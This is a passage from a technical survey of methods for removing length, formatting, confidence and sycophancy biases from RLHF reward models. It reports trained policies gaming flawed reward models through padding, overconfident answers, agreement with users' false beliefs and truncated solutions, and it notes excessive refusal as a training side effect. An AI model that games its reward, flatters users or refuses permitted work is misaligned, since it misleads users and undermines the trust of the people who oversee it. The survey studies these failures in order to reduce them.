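This is meant to estimate what the scores would be if the two responses did not differ in these features, but information about the features can still reach the score through any neuron not on the list.

The right number of neurons for one feature depends on the numbers chosen for the others, because features can be correlated. Long answers, for example, tend to have more paragraphs. With seven options for $k$ and five features, there are $7^5 = 16{,}807$ combinations. An optimizer tried 100 of them and selected 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.09% in the larger FsfairX. The search gets much harder with more features. Twenty would give about $8 \times 10^{16}$ combinations, although a good optimizer would need to try only a tiny share of them.

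The gains on individual biases were small. The table shows accuracy on pairs where the better response has *less* of the feature, which a biased model is likely to get wrong. The last column gives results for a much cruder correction that subtracts 0.001 per character from the score.

| Feature | GRM, before → after | FsfairX, before → after | FsfairX with length penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 89.3 → 89.4 | 77.9 → 78.0 | 85.1 |
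| Paragraphs | 90.7 → 89.6 | 75.6 → 74.9 | 86.6 |
| Overlap | 89.9 → 90.3 | 82.5 → 83.3 | 86.0 |
| Exclamation marks | 85.6 → 85.6 | 71.1 → 72.2 | 77.3 |
| Bold text | 100 → 100 | 66.7 → 66.7 | 66.7 |

No feature improved by much more than one point, and accuracy on paragraphs fell for both models. The figures for bold text probably come from only a handful of pairs. On FsfairX, the length penalty did far better than the neuron method on four of the five features and had higher overall accuracy (89.7% against 86.8%). But it lost 1.7 points on pairs in which the better response is longer. The neuron method lost nothing on those pairs, so it avoids overcorrection, though partly because it corrects so little.

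The study is especially useful as evidence because the researchers trained policies with the corrected reward models and then measured all five features in one policy's answers. They used the reward models to pick the best and worst of five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, then trained two language models, Llama 3 and Gemma 2, on those choices with direct preference optimization. Correcting the reward models raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval in all four combinations, by 0.4 to 4.4 points. A Llama policy trained with one of the small corrected reward models reached 41.9% on this measure, compared with 40.6% for one trained with an uncorrected reward model with 70 billion parameters.

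The correction had less effect on the features themselves. Training Gemma on GRM's uncorrected choices lengthened its answers by an average of 215 characters, and the correction removed 27 of these. It removed 1.1 of the 6.4 extra bold markers per answer, but nearly all of the extra paragraphs. With FsfairX, the correction left answer length essentially unchanged, as well as how often FsfairX picked the longer response when labelling the training data (63.2% before, 63.4% after). Policies trained on FsfairX's corrected choices still won more often, which supports the method, but the improvement is hard to attribute to removing length bias.

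In this experiment, exclamation marks became more frequent when corrections targeted length alone. With GRM, the length penalty cut the average answer from 1,538 to 1,194 characters, which is shorter than before any training, while exclamation marks rose from 0.50 to 0.66 per answer. The correction by Huang and colleagues raised them to 0.62. Suppressing all five features together left them at 0.49. These averages come from one small benchmark, so the rise might be noise, but it would be expected if optimization pressure moved from length to another feature.

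*SteerRM* also edits activations at scoring time, but it works with the features of a sparse autoencoder, a network that describes each activation vector as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. This can be more precise than holding a single neuron fixed, which can remove more than the intended feature because a neuron often helps to represent several unrelated things. A dictionary entry is more likely to represent only one thing, although this depends on the dictionary's quality.

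### Penalizing bias during training

If developers can retrain the reward model, they can discourage it from representing a bias in the first place. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (Li, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty based on mutual information, which is zero exactly when knowing one quantity reveals nothing about another. Unlike ordinary correlation, mutual information also detects nonlinear relationships.

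Let $b_i$ record whether the chosen response in pair $i$ is the longer one, and let $\Delta h_i$ be the difference between the activations on the two responses. A small classifier $q$ tries to predict $b_i$ from $\Delta h_i$. For a batch of $B$ pairs, the method adds $\lambda$ times the following quantity to the usual training loss:

$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{i}\Big[\log q(b_i \mid \Delta h_i) - \frac{1}{B}\sum_{j}\log q(b_j \mid \Delta h_i)\Big].$$

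The first term measures how well the classifier predicts the true label, and the second measures how well the same prediction fits labels from across the batch. If the activations contain no information about which response is longer, the two terms are equal on average and the penalty is zero. Training alternates between improving the classifier and adjusting the reward model to make the classifier less accurate. Because the score is computed from the activations, it cannot contain more information about the bias than they do.

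The penalty treats spurious and legitimate uses of length alike. If longer answers really are better in the training data, activations that reveal quality also reveal something about length, and a strong enough penalty will suppress both. Li and colleagues found this trade-off when they varied $\lambda$. Raising it from 1 to 10 increased accuracy on the hard setting of RM-Bench from 47.9% to 64.4%, but accuracy fell from 88.9% to 74.9% on the easy setting, where the better response also has the more attractive style. At the recommended value of 1, the correlation between score and length was 0.47, compared with 0.53 for ordinary training. This reduction is modest and falls short of the elimination promised in the paper's title, though some of the remaining correlation may reflect real differences in quality.

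They then trained policies with the length-corrected reward model, using Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Llama 3.1's average score over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8 to 66.2, compared with 63.3 when trained with an uncorrected Skywork reward model. About three-quarters of the improvement over the starting model came from a single trivia benchmark. On another benchmark, answers averaged 679 tokens instead of 754. So the correction still worked under optimization, in that answers got shorter and performance did not suffer. Length is the only listed feature that the paper reports measuring in the trained policies.

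The researchers introduced a formatting bias by adding training pairs in which a response with bold text or a list beat an otherwise identical plain one. These pairs made up only about 2% of the data, yet an ordinary reward model trained on the data preferred bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. The penalty reduced both figures to between 51% and 52%. Accuracy rose by 6 to 9 points on three parts of RewardBench and fell by 5 on the fourth.

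Li and colleagues directly tested joint removal on length bias and a planted form of sycophancy. They inserted "Yes, you are right" into one response, usually the chosen one, in 40% or 80% of training pairs, and gave the reward model a separate penalty for each bias. The accuracy figures below are for test pairs in which the worse response opens with that phrase.

| Share of pairs with the phrase | Measure | No correction | That bias corrected alone | Both corrected |
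|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Correlation of score with length | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.44 |
| 40% | Accuracy against flattery | 82.6% | 88.6% | 84.4% |
| 80% | Correlation of score with length | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 80% | Accuracy against flattery | 79.7% | 86.2% | 85.1% |

The joint correction improved on the uncorrected model in every row, so the two penalties do not simply cancel each other out. But each penalty achieved less than it did alone. In the 40% setting, the joint model kept less than a third of the gain against flattery. Its overall accuracy on RM-Bench was still the highest of the models compared, at 70.0%, against 67.3% without correction and 68.4% with the length penalty alone. The researchers tested the joint model only as a reward model and did not train a policy on it. It is also unknown whether the interference would grow with five or ten penalties.

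Developers can also intervene in training by changing how much each example counts. Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) do this with susceptibilities, which measure how a chosen behavior of a model responds to a small change in the weight of part of its training data. A developer who knows how each part of the data affects several biases can look for one set of data weights that reduces all of them, provided the changes are small enough for the estimates to remain accurate.

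### Splitting the representation in two

The methods so far need a list of biases. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* tries to do without one. Its method, CausalRM, compresses the activation vector into a "causal" part with 128 numbers and a "non-causal" part with 512, and the reward head sees only the causal part. Several training objectives enforce the division:

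- The causal part must predict which response people chose, while a penalty limits how much information it can hold.
- A second head tries to predict the same choices from the non-causal part, and training pushes the representation to make this head fail.
- The two parts together must suffice to reconstruct the original activations.

These objectives do not guarantee that the part labeled "causal" contains only true causes of preference. Suppose annotators prefer longer answers for no good reason. Length then helps to predict their choices, so the second objective pushes length out of the non-causal part, and the first favors encoding it in the causal part. Only the limit on information counteracts this. The paper acknowledges that recovering true causes from observed preferences is generally an open problem, and its proof that the causal part can be identified requires additional assumptions.

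CausalRM still did well in experiments. The researchers planted another stock phrase, "Sure, here is the response:", in 80% of the chosen responses and 20% of the rejected ones, and tested the reward models on pairs where the phrase appeared at random. Compared with training on clean data, accuracy on dialogue fell by 11.4 points for an ordinary reward model and 1.7 points for CausalRM. In mathematics, CausalRM's average score also varied less with length than the scores of two methods designed to correct for length, though this does not rule out that padding a response changes its score. The experiments on length and on the stock phrase used separate reward models for separate tasks, so they do not test whether the method can remove both biases at once.

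Policies trained with PPO improved too. On the main mathematics benchmarks, the policy trained with CausalRM answered 74.0% of questions correctly, compared with 67.8% for the policy trained with an ordinary reward model. In dialogue, an AI judge preferred the CausalRM policy's answers 55% of the time and the other policy's 12% of the time, with the rest tied.

The most instructive result comes from InfoRM, a competing method that compresses the activations without splitting them. Its reward model for mathematics was 66.1% accurate on pairs of solutions, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9%. But the policy trained on it reached only 48.0%, about 20 points below the policy trained on the ordinary reward model and far below the model from which training started. It had started writing truncated solutions that often lacked a final answer in the required format. A reward model designed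 for robustness can therefore score acceptably on test pairs and still have a flaw that appears only when a policy is optimized against it.

### How much of this is joint removal

Fein and colleagues could not remove sycophancy, whereas both methods that retrain the reward model reportedly succeeded. The results differ mostly because the researchers tested different things. The retraining methods were tested on a stock phrase at the start of a response, which is a simple surface cue, like an exclamation mark, and is unrelated to whether the answer is correct. Agreement with a user's claim is useful if the claim is true and harmful if it is false, so a reward model can't distinguish the two cases without assessing the claim. The successes therefore show that current methods can handle a planted phrase, but not that they can handle this harder form of sycophancy.

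The case for jointly removing biases tied to surface features is reasonable but limited. Projection combines several corrections with little loss of accuracy, and the two information penalties reduce both of their targets. Only the experiment with neurons applies a joint correction, trains a policy with it, and measures every listed feature in that policy, and most of those features barely changed.

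| Method | Features | Corrected together? | Key result | Tested under optimization? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Projection of probes | Length, position, hedging, stated confidence; failed on sycophancy | Yes, but without repeating each bias test | RewardBench 2 accuracy 70.1% → 69.3% | Best-of-64 with the length probe only; length measured |
| Neurons held at medians | Length, paragraphs, overlap, exclamation marks, bold text | Yes, all five | Gains of about 1 point or less per feature | Yes, with trained policies; all five features measured |
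| Mutual-information penalty | Length, stock phrase, formatting | Only length with the phrase | Both improved, each by less than when corrected alone | Policies trained for the length correction only; length measured |
| Split representation | No list; tested on length and a stock phrase | No, tested separately | Accuracy lost to the phrase: 1.7 points instead of 11.4 | Policies trained; judged on accuracy and win rate |

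## The case that removing one bias shifts exploitation to another

In the experiment with neurons, a simple length penalty made one policy's answers shorter but also gave them more exclamation marks. The increase in exclamation marks may have been chance, but Lamparth and colleagues argue that developers should expect such side effects when they correct one bias in isolation.

The features behind a reward model's biases tend to be correlated, and many carry some real information about quality. A longer answer, for example, is a little more likely to be thorough. If a developer removes the reward for length, training still rewards the policy for sounding confident. Padding an answer no longer raises the score, but deleting "I'm not entirely sure, but" still does. The policy may therefore come to sound more confident without becoming more accurate. Such bias substitution has precedents in image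 classifiers, where suppressing one shortcut can increase reliance on another.

The problem could compound, because developers rarely know all of a reward model's biases in advance. They train a policy, notice a flaw in its answers, correct the score and train again. If each correction shifts exploitation to another feature, each round creates the bias that the next has to fix. A developer could then report several successful corrections even though the policy had not improved.

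### Reliance, corrections and outcomes

Lamparth and colleagues make the argument precise by describing each response with a list of numbers $\Phi = (\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K)$, such as its length and its confidence. The linear reliance of a score $r$ on these features is the set of weights in the best linear approximation of the score on the audit distribution:

$$g = \big(\mathbb{E}[\Phi\Phi^\top]\big)^{-1}\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi\, r].$$

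This is ordinary multiple regression. The weight on length estimates how much the score rises with length when the other listed features stay the same. The basic single-feature correction subtracts that contribution:

$$r_{\text{new}}(x, y) = r(x, y) - g_i\,\phi_i(x, y).$$

On the audit distribution, the correction reduces the score's reliance on feature $i$ to zero and leaves its reliance on every other feature unchanged. It therefore does not make the score depend more on confidence, so any substitution comes from how the policy responds to the new score.

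Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing the best policy under the old score with the best policy under the new one, using the same KL penalty $\beta$ for both. They measure how the average true reward changes and check whether the average of any other spurious feature changes.

| Average true reward | Other spurious features unchanged | Another spurious feature changed |
|---|---|---|
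| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Overcorrection can happen because the developer subtracted too much or because the feature was partly worth rewarding. Lamparth and colleagues suggest trying weaker versions of the same correction. If one of them raises true reward above its original level, the full correction was too strong.

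Averages in real data always shift a little, so a change counts only if it exceeds the statistical noise. Telling real changes from noise gets harder as the number of features grows. If none of 20 independent features has really changed, testing each at the usual 5% level will still flag at least one 64% of the time. Lamparth and colleagues do not adjust for this because they would rather raise a false alarm than miss a substitution.

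They also prove that no test on a fixed set of responses can reliably distinguish between success, substitution and overcorrection, so their main evidence comes from training policies.

### A length penalty in training

Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with GRPO for 600 steps on general-purpose prompts, using an 8-billion-parameter Skywork reward model. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points from the reward model's score for every 100 tokens in a response, and repeated each setting with four random seeds.

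They then asked each policy 1,000 open-ended trivia questions from the TriviaQA benchmark and had it state how likely its answer was to be right. They also used 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The last test measured sycophancy: a user questions an answer, and the policy can stand by it or change it.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty 4 | Penalty 8 |
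|---|---|---|---|---|
| Response length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| MMLU accuracy | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| Correct answers abandoned when questioned | 0.65 | 0.58 | 0.65 | 0.60 |

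The penalty shortened responses as intended. At the higher setting, the policy also became more confident and much less accurate on open-ended questions, and its stated confidence became a worse guide to its accuracy. Training without a penalty caused none of these changes, so the penalty caused them. MMLU accuracy held steady, which is evidence against a general loss of ability, and sycophancy did not change significantly. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful substitution, in which the pressure shifted to confidence.

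The experiment shows that a length penalty can work as intended on length and leave a standard benchmark score unchanged, yet still do serious damage elsewhere. Because it tested only one small model, it can't show how often this happens or whether it happens to larger models. Even the size of the effect in this model is uncertain, since the 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy with a penalty of 8 runs from 0.29 to 0.52.

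It is also doubtful that the damage came from removing a bias. Training without a penalty lengthened responses by only 12 tokens, perhaps partly because the researchers capped them at 256. A penalty of 4 returned responses to about their original length, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were too small to distinguish from noise. (Lamparth and colleagues attribute this to having only four seeds, which is possible.) The clear damage appeared with the penalty of 8, which made responses shorter than they had been before training. At that setting, a response with 100 extra tokens has to score 8 points higher before the penalty to break even, which corresponds to odds of about 3,000 to 1 under the Bradley–Terry formula. In a separate test, the same reward model had only a weak preference for length, with an average correlation of 0.13 between score and length among answers to the same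 prompt. The higher penalty probably replaced a mild preference for long answers with a strong preference for short ones, which would be a new bias. Subtracting only the model's estimated reliance on length might not have caused the same damage.

The evidence that the pressure moved to confidence is indirect too. Average confidence exceeded accuracy by 0.24 without a penalty and by 0.43 with a penalty of 8. Lower accuracy accounts for 0.15 of that increase and higher confidence for only 0.04, so the policy became more overconfident mainly because it was wrong more often. Lamparth and colleagues did not test whether the reward model gave higher scores to the more confident responses that the policy wrote during training. They also did not measure whether the policy declined to answer more often, which would also lower its accuracy, though they consider this unlikely.

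### Other training runs

Evidence from other training runs is mixed. Lamparth and colleagues cite Yuchun Miao and colleagues, who used the same kind of length penalty with PPO on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Answer quality still declined late in training, and the remaining problem was excessive refusal, which has little to do with length. But Miao and colleagues showed this only through examples and did not compare refusals with those of a policy trained without the penalty, so the excessive refusals may have occurred without it too.

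In *Side effects of length penalty in RL*, Luc Feron and a co-author trained two models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics with a penalty on the length of their written reasoning. They found some laziness and shortcut-taking, but nothing they considered too concerning. The reasoning became more faithful in a test that plants hints in multiple-choice questions. However, mathematical answers can be checked, so there may have been no learned preference for confidence that the models could exploit. The result suggests that whether a length penalty does harm depends on what else the score rewards.

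A more encouraging approach is to keep adding corrections while the policy trains. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) had a language model periodically inspect the policy's responses and write penalties for bad behaviors that the reward model seemed to encourage. In clinical counseling and creative writing, training on the reward model alone eventually lowered performance on outside benchmarks. Adding the growing list of penalties let training go on longer and improved performance. The penalties still helped after the researchers retrained the reward model on the behaviors they had found, which suggests that fixing the known exploits left others available. This supports the claim that exploitation shifts to other flaws, but it also shows that developers can make progress by penalizing new exploits as they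 appear.

### An example with two biases

A small calculation shows how substitution can arise from correlations alone. The numbers are invented for illustration, but the formulas from Lamparth and colleagues apply to them.

Suppose each response has a quality, a length and a level of confidence. Under the reference policy, all three follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, because better answers tend to be somewhat longer. Length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, because hedging takes words. Quality and confidence are uncorrelated. The true reward is quality, and the proxy reward is

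$$r = \text{quality} + 0.6 \times \text{length} + 0.6 \times \text{confidence}.$$

Write $c$ for the weights in the score and $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the features, which here contains the correlations. The optimal policy multiplies the reference probabilities by $\exp(r/\beta)$, and for normal distributions this only moves the averages:

$$\text{new averages} = \frac{\Sigma c}{\beta}, \qquad \text{KL divergence} = \frac{c^\top \Sigma\, c}{2\beta^2}.$$

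Each feature's average therefore depends on its own weight and on the weights of the features correlated with it. With $\beta = 1$, average confidence is $0.6 - 0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. The second term comes from the reward for length, which lowers confidence because long answers tend to be hedged. Removing that reward doubles average confidence to 0.6.

| Score used for training | Average length | Average confidence | Average quality | KL divergence | Quality at a KL divergence of 0.5 |
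|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Length removed | 0 | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Confidence removed | 0.9 | −0.3 | 1.18 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| Both removed | 0.3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Removing length lowers average length from 0.6 to exactly 0. That is too low, because better answers tend to be longer and a policy trained on quality alone would average 0.3. A developer who measured only length would still think the removal had worked perfectly.

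The quality column also needs adjusting for a fair comparison, because removing a term usually makes the score vary less, so the same $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference policy. In the last column, $\beta$ is adjusted so that every policy has the same KL divergence. Quality is then 0.90 with the original score, 0.86 with length removed and 1.00 with both biases removed. Removing only length lowered quality because the two biases had partly cancelled each other.

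The example supports removing both biases together as much as it supports the warning about correcting only one. Once both biases are gone, the score is quality itself, and no other score can produce higher quality at the same KL divergence. Even halving both weights gives a quality of 0.97, compared with 0.86 from removing the length bias entirely. In this kind of model, shrinking all the spurious weights by the same proportion never lowers quality, whatever the correlations are.

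A developer who tries one correction at a time could miss this. Removing the length bias alone lowers quality from 0.90 to 0.86, and removing the confidence bias alone leaves it at 0.90, so neither correction looks worth keeping. Removing both raises quality to 1.00. The order makes no difference here, since Lamparth and colleagues note that linear corrections to a fixed score give the same result whether a developer applies them one after another or all at once. This no longer holds if the developer mixes different kinds of correction or estimates new directions after each step.

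The calculation assumes that the score contains quality in full and that the developer knows both biases. If there were a third bias that nobody had noticed, removing the first two could backfire, as removing length alone does here.

### When substitution is only a label

The definitions above can also mislead, because even a perfect repair can count as a harmful substitution. If the score in the example were quality plus 0.6 times length, with no reward for confidence, removing length would leave a perfect score. Average confidence would still rise from −0.3 to 0, because the policy would no longer favor long, hedged answers. With $\beta = 1$, average quality would fall from 1.18 to 1.00, because the policy would move less far.

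Lamparth and colleagues recommend rescaling the corrected score to its original size, partly to avoid this kind of confusion. In the example, rescaling has the same effect as comparing policies at equal KL divergence, and quality then rises, as it should. The repair still counts only as a contaminated success, because confidence changed. But the corrected score does not reward confidence, and average confidence has only returned to its level under the reference policy.

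The definition also leaves out the direction of the change, which matters. If the correlation between length and confidence in the original example were +0.5 instead of −0.5, removing length would lower average confidence from 0.9 to 0.6, and quality at equal KL divergence would rise from 0.76 to 0.86. Correcting one bias would also reduce the other. In the simulation that Lamparth and colleagues label harmful substitution, the average of the second spurious feature also falls, by 0.16. True reward falls as well, but exploitation has not moved to the second feature in any ordinary sense.

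Whether correcting one bias shifts exploitation to another depends heavily on how the features are correlated in the policy's responses. The warning looks justified for length and confidence. Lamparth and colleagues cite evidence that language models write longer answers when they are uncertain, while reward models tend to penalize hedging. Pushing the policy toward shorter answers is therefore likely to make its answers more confident too.

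The evidence conflicts on whether penalizing length would increase sycophancy. Lamparth and colleagues analyzed 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts where other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. After adjusting for the model and the post, responses that endorsed the poster's behavior were about 125 characters shorter than the others, so a length penalty might encourage sycophancy. But when the models gave separate one-word verdicts on the same posts, whether they sided with the poster was not reliably related to the length of their full responses. Lamparth and colleagues also cite an experiment by Mohammad Beigi and colleagues in which a policy trained to exploit only one of the two biases, sycophancy or a preference for verbose answers, came to exploit the other more. This suggests that correcting for length might instead reduce sycophancy.

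## When is a feature spurious? Biased labels and partly informative features

Annotators of the Skywork data tended to pick responses with lists. A multicalibrated reward model would keep this preference, while an invariant one would ignore lists even where they make an answer easier to follow. A developer choosing between these methods needs to know whether the preference is a bias, and can't tell from the comparisons alone.

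Annotators may reward things they shouldn't, such as agreement with a user who is wrong. Separately, a feature can be a fair sign of quality in ordinary responses but stop indicating quality once a policy learns to add it for reward.

### Asking people about one feature at a time

One way to decide whether a feature is spurious is to vary only that feature and ask people which version they prefer. Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, a language model wrote two versions of an answer to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature. Three people judged each pair, and the majority vote counted as the human preference. The researchers compared these preferences with those of four reward models trained on Skywork data and three commercial language models acting as judges.

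The models preferred the version with more of the feature in over 60% of pairs, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4%. (The paper calls this disagreement "miscalibration", but it is unrelated to the calibration of predicted probabilities.) On average, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) and positively with those of a strong reward model (+0.36).

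The averages hide large differences between features. The reward models' strongest preference was for structure (lists), at 89.5%, but this was also the feature on which they disagreed with people least, in about 15% of pairs. People liked the structured versions about as much, so by this test the preference for structure is hardly a bias. On vagueness and jargon, the reward models did worse than chance, disagreeing with people in more than half of pairs.

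The disagreement rate is a crude measure, though. If a reward model and a group of people each preferred structure in 89.5% of pairs, but for unrelated reasons, they would still disagree in only 19%. So the low figure mostly reflects a shared preference for lists, and is little evidence of whether the models can identify which answers suit one. With sycophancy, the reward models preferred the flattering version slightly less often than people did, but disagreed with people in 40.6% of pairs.

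The answer also depends on how preferences are measured. Annotators of the training data slightly preferred jargon, but people liked it less when it was the main difference between two answers. They liked structure more under the same conditions. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that a feature is more noticeable in isolation. Jargon in ordinary responses may also come with real expertise, which rewriting a response to include jargon doesn't add.

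They then tried to correct the reward models with new training pairs. They took comparisons in which neither response had the feature, had GPT-4o add it to the rejected response, and trained the models to keep preferring the chosen one. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed. Disagreement fell most for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1), and slightly for length (3.4), but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for structure and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy.

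With 100 pairs per feature, changes of three to five points could be noise. But the two increases are what one would expect, because the reward models had not been overvaluing structure or sycophancy relative to people. Every new pair puts the feature in the losing response, so training on these pairs teaches a model to penalize it and overcorrects a model that already weighted it correctly. When Bharadwaj and colleagues corrected several biases together, they saw improvements on length, jargon and vagueness, the same features for which the single corrections had worked.

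### Labels that reward agreement

Comparing reward models with people only works if people reward the right things. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) studies a case where people may instead reward agreement with the user. It cites a 2024 study by Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, who found that annotators were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs, even after controlling for truthfulness and other qualities.

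When a user states a false belief in a prompt, some responses may agree with it and others correct it. The annotators' bias toward agreement can be measured as the log-odds that they prefer the agreeing response, averaged over every pair of one agreeing and one correcting response to that prompt. If the Bradley–Terry formula describes the annotators exactly and data are unlimited, a perfectly trained reward model reproduces this bias in full, because its average score for agreeing responses exceeds its average for correcting ones by the same amount.

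Optimization then amplifies the bias. Suppose annotators prefer agreement 60% of the time in every such pair, which gives a score gap of 0.41, and the reference policy agrees with the false belief in 30% of its responses. With $\beta = 0.1$, the optimal policy agrees with it in 96% of its responses.

Responses with a feature can win most comparisons even when their average log-odds of winning are negative, because rare but strong judgments weigh heavily in that average. If annotators preferred the agreeing response 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, and only 1% of the time in the tenth, agreeing responses would win 54% of comparisons, but correcting responses would have the higher average score.

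To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took many prompts containing a user's mistake, generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting responses to each, and scored them with public reward models. The correcting responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses did on 30% to 40%. As N grew, best-of-N selection made answers more sycophantic on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less sycophantic on the others.

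Multicalibration doesn't protect against this bias, because it fits the score to the same labels. The bias can be measured as an error only if the labels come from someone who knows that the user is wrong.

Shapira and colleagues say their analysis supports using feedback from explicit rules or from other models. That may not help by itself, because in tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, the commercial language models preferred the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it only about half the time. A simpler remedy might be to have someone other than the author of a prompt judge the responses. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this would reduce the bias, since a rater who shares the user's mistake tends to prefer the answer that repeats it.

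They also derive a correction that, on prompts containing a false belief, subtracts a penalty from the reward for responses that agree with it. The penalty is just large enough to keep agreement from rising above its level in the reference policy. In the example above, it would be 0.41. They prove that no other policy that keeps agreement from rising above that level is closer, in KL divergence, to the one that uncorrected training would produce, but they have not trained a policy with the correction. Applying the penalty requires knowing which beliefs are false, the same distinction that the projection method failed on.

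### When longer answers are better

Correcting for length might remove something people want. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) introduced a simple correction that balances the training data. If longer responses win more often than shorter ones at a given difference in length, the developer discards some of the comparisons that the longer response won, until longer and shorter responses win equally often.

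Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested this on WebGPT, a set of 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open questions. They also tested Odin, a method that trains separate scores for quality and length and then discards the length score. Their own method keeps both scores and learns from each prompt how much length should count. They then trained a policy with PPO on each reward model and had GPT-4o compare its answers with those of the policy trained on the ordinary reward model.

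| Reward model | Accuracy | Correlation of score with length | Failures when the chosen answer is shorter | Failures on the other pairs | Policy's average answer (tokens) | Policy's wins / losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 0.51 | 64% | 19% | 261 | |
| Balanced data | 59.1% | −0.11 | 37% | 44% | 125 | 25% / 45% |
| Odin | 57.9% | −0.07 | 39% | 45% | 206 | 28% / 31% |
| Length weighted by prompt | 63.2% | −0.02 | 47% | 30% | 228 | 37% / 28% |

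Balancing raised the failure rate from 19% to 44% on the pairs that Bu and colleagues call length-sensitive. They describe these as questions where people legitimately want detail, but they sorted the pairs only by whether the chosen answer was the shorter one, so the label doesn't show whether a longer answer deserved to win. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a length-biased reward model does well on pairs with a longer winner for trivial reasons. Any correction that removes the preference for length will therefore produce more failures on those pairs, even if it does no harm.

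The trained policies are better evidence of overcorrection. Answers averaged 198 tokens before reinforcement learning and 125 after training on the balanced reward model, and that policy lost far more often than it won. Even this result depends on how GPT-4o judges length. GPT-4o was one of the three judges in the tests by Bharadwaj and colleagues, and those judges differed most from people on length and vagueness.

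Varying the weight on length with the prompt is a sensible way to treat a partly informative feature, and it gave the best accuracy and the best policy in the table. But the reward model learns these weights from the same comparisons, so if annotators reward padding on some kinds of questions, the model will learn to reward it there too.

### Why more comparisons do not settle the question

Suppose annotators still prefer the longer of two answers, with log-odds of 0.4, after a researcher adjusts for everything else that can be measured. Longer answers may contain details that readers need, or annotators may skim and take length as a sign of effort. Both explanations predict the same choices, so a million more comparisons would make the estimate of 0.4 more precise but would not show which explanation is correct.

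Lamparth and colleagues state that preference data alone cannot fully identify which features cause quality and which merely accompany it. Their definition of a spurious feature refers to the true reward, which comparisons do not reveal. The definition is also conservative, so a feature like length, which is linked to quality in several ways, may count as relevant even if part of its influence is spurious.

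Unbiased annotators would not solve the problem either. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, assume that people ignore spurious features completely, and show that a reward fitted to their choices can still depend on those features. They study direct preference optimization with a reward that is a weighted sum of features. When score differences are small, the fitted weights $w$ satisfy

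$$\Sigma w = 2\mu,$$

where $\mu$ is the average difference in features between the chosen and the rejected response, and $\Sigma$ is the matrix of average products of these differences. A spurious feature generally gets some weight if it is more common in chosen responses or if it is correlated with a feature that matters. Since $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ describe the source of the data, more data from the same source leaves the weights where they are.

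However, the two effects cancel and the spurious weight is zero if people follow the Bradley–Terry formula and the model measures everything they care about perfectly. If the model measures quality imperfectly, length can get a weight even when people don't care about it. For example, suppose differences in quality and in length each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.3, and the model's measurement of quality contains an independent error, also with variance 1. In the same approximation, the fitted reward gives measured quality a weight of 0.48 and length a weight of 0.16, whereas without the error the weights would be 1 and 0. Length gets this weight because it carries information about the part of quality that the model fails to measure.

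Here, aiming for accuracy conflicts with enforcing invariance. The weight on length improves predictions on the audit distribution, so a method that aims at accuracy tends to keep it. But once a policy learns to pad its answers, that weight rewards padding, and an invariance method would have removed it. A reward model that measured quality perfectly would meet both aims. Padding would not change its scores, and long answers would still score higher on average because they would be better.

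Researchers sometimes train a reward model to give the same distribution of scores in every length range, as a substitute for invariance to padding. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, do this with a training penalty because answers that differ only in length are hard to write. They acknowledge that equal distributions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance, and necessary only if their causal diagram is right. If good answers tend to be longer, a score equal to quality would not have equal distributions across lengths. They say in a footnote that "true" causality means what the user believes to be true. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* treats length and style as non-causal from the start. In both papers, the researchers decide which features are spurious and do not test that judgment against data.

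### What edits, rubrics and ties add

The missing information has to come from outside ordinary comparisons, for example from people's stated reasons for their preferences. In robot tasks, *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (2026) found that methods using only comparisons soon stopped improving as the number of comparisons grew from 200 to 2,000, while a method that also used people's reasons kept improving.

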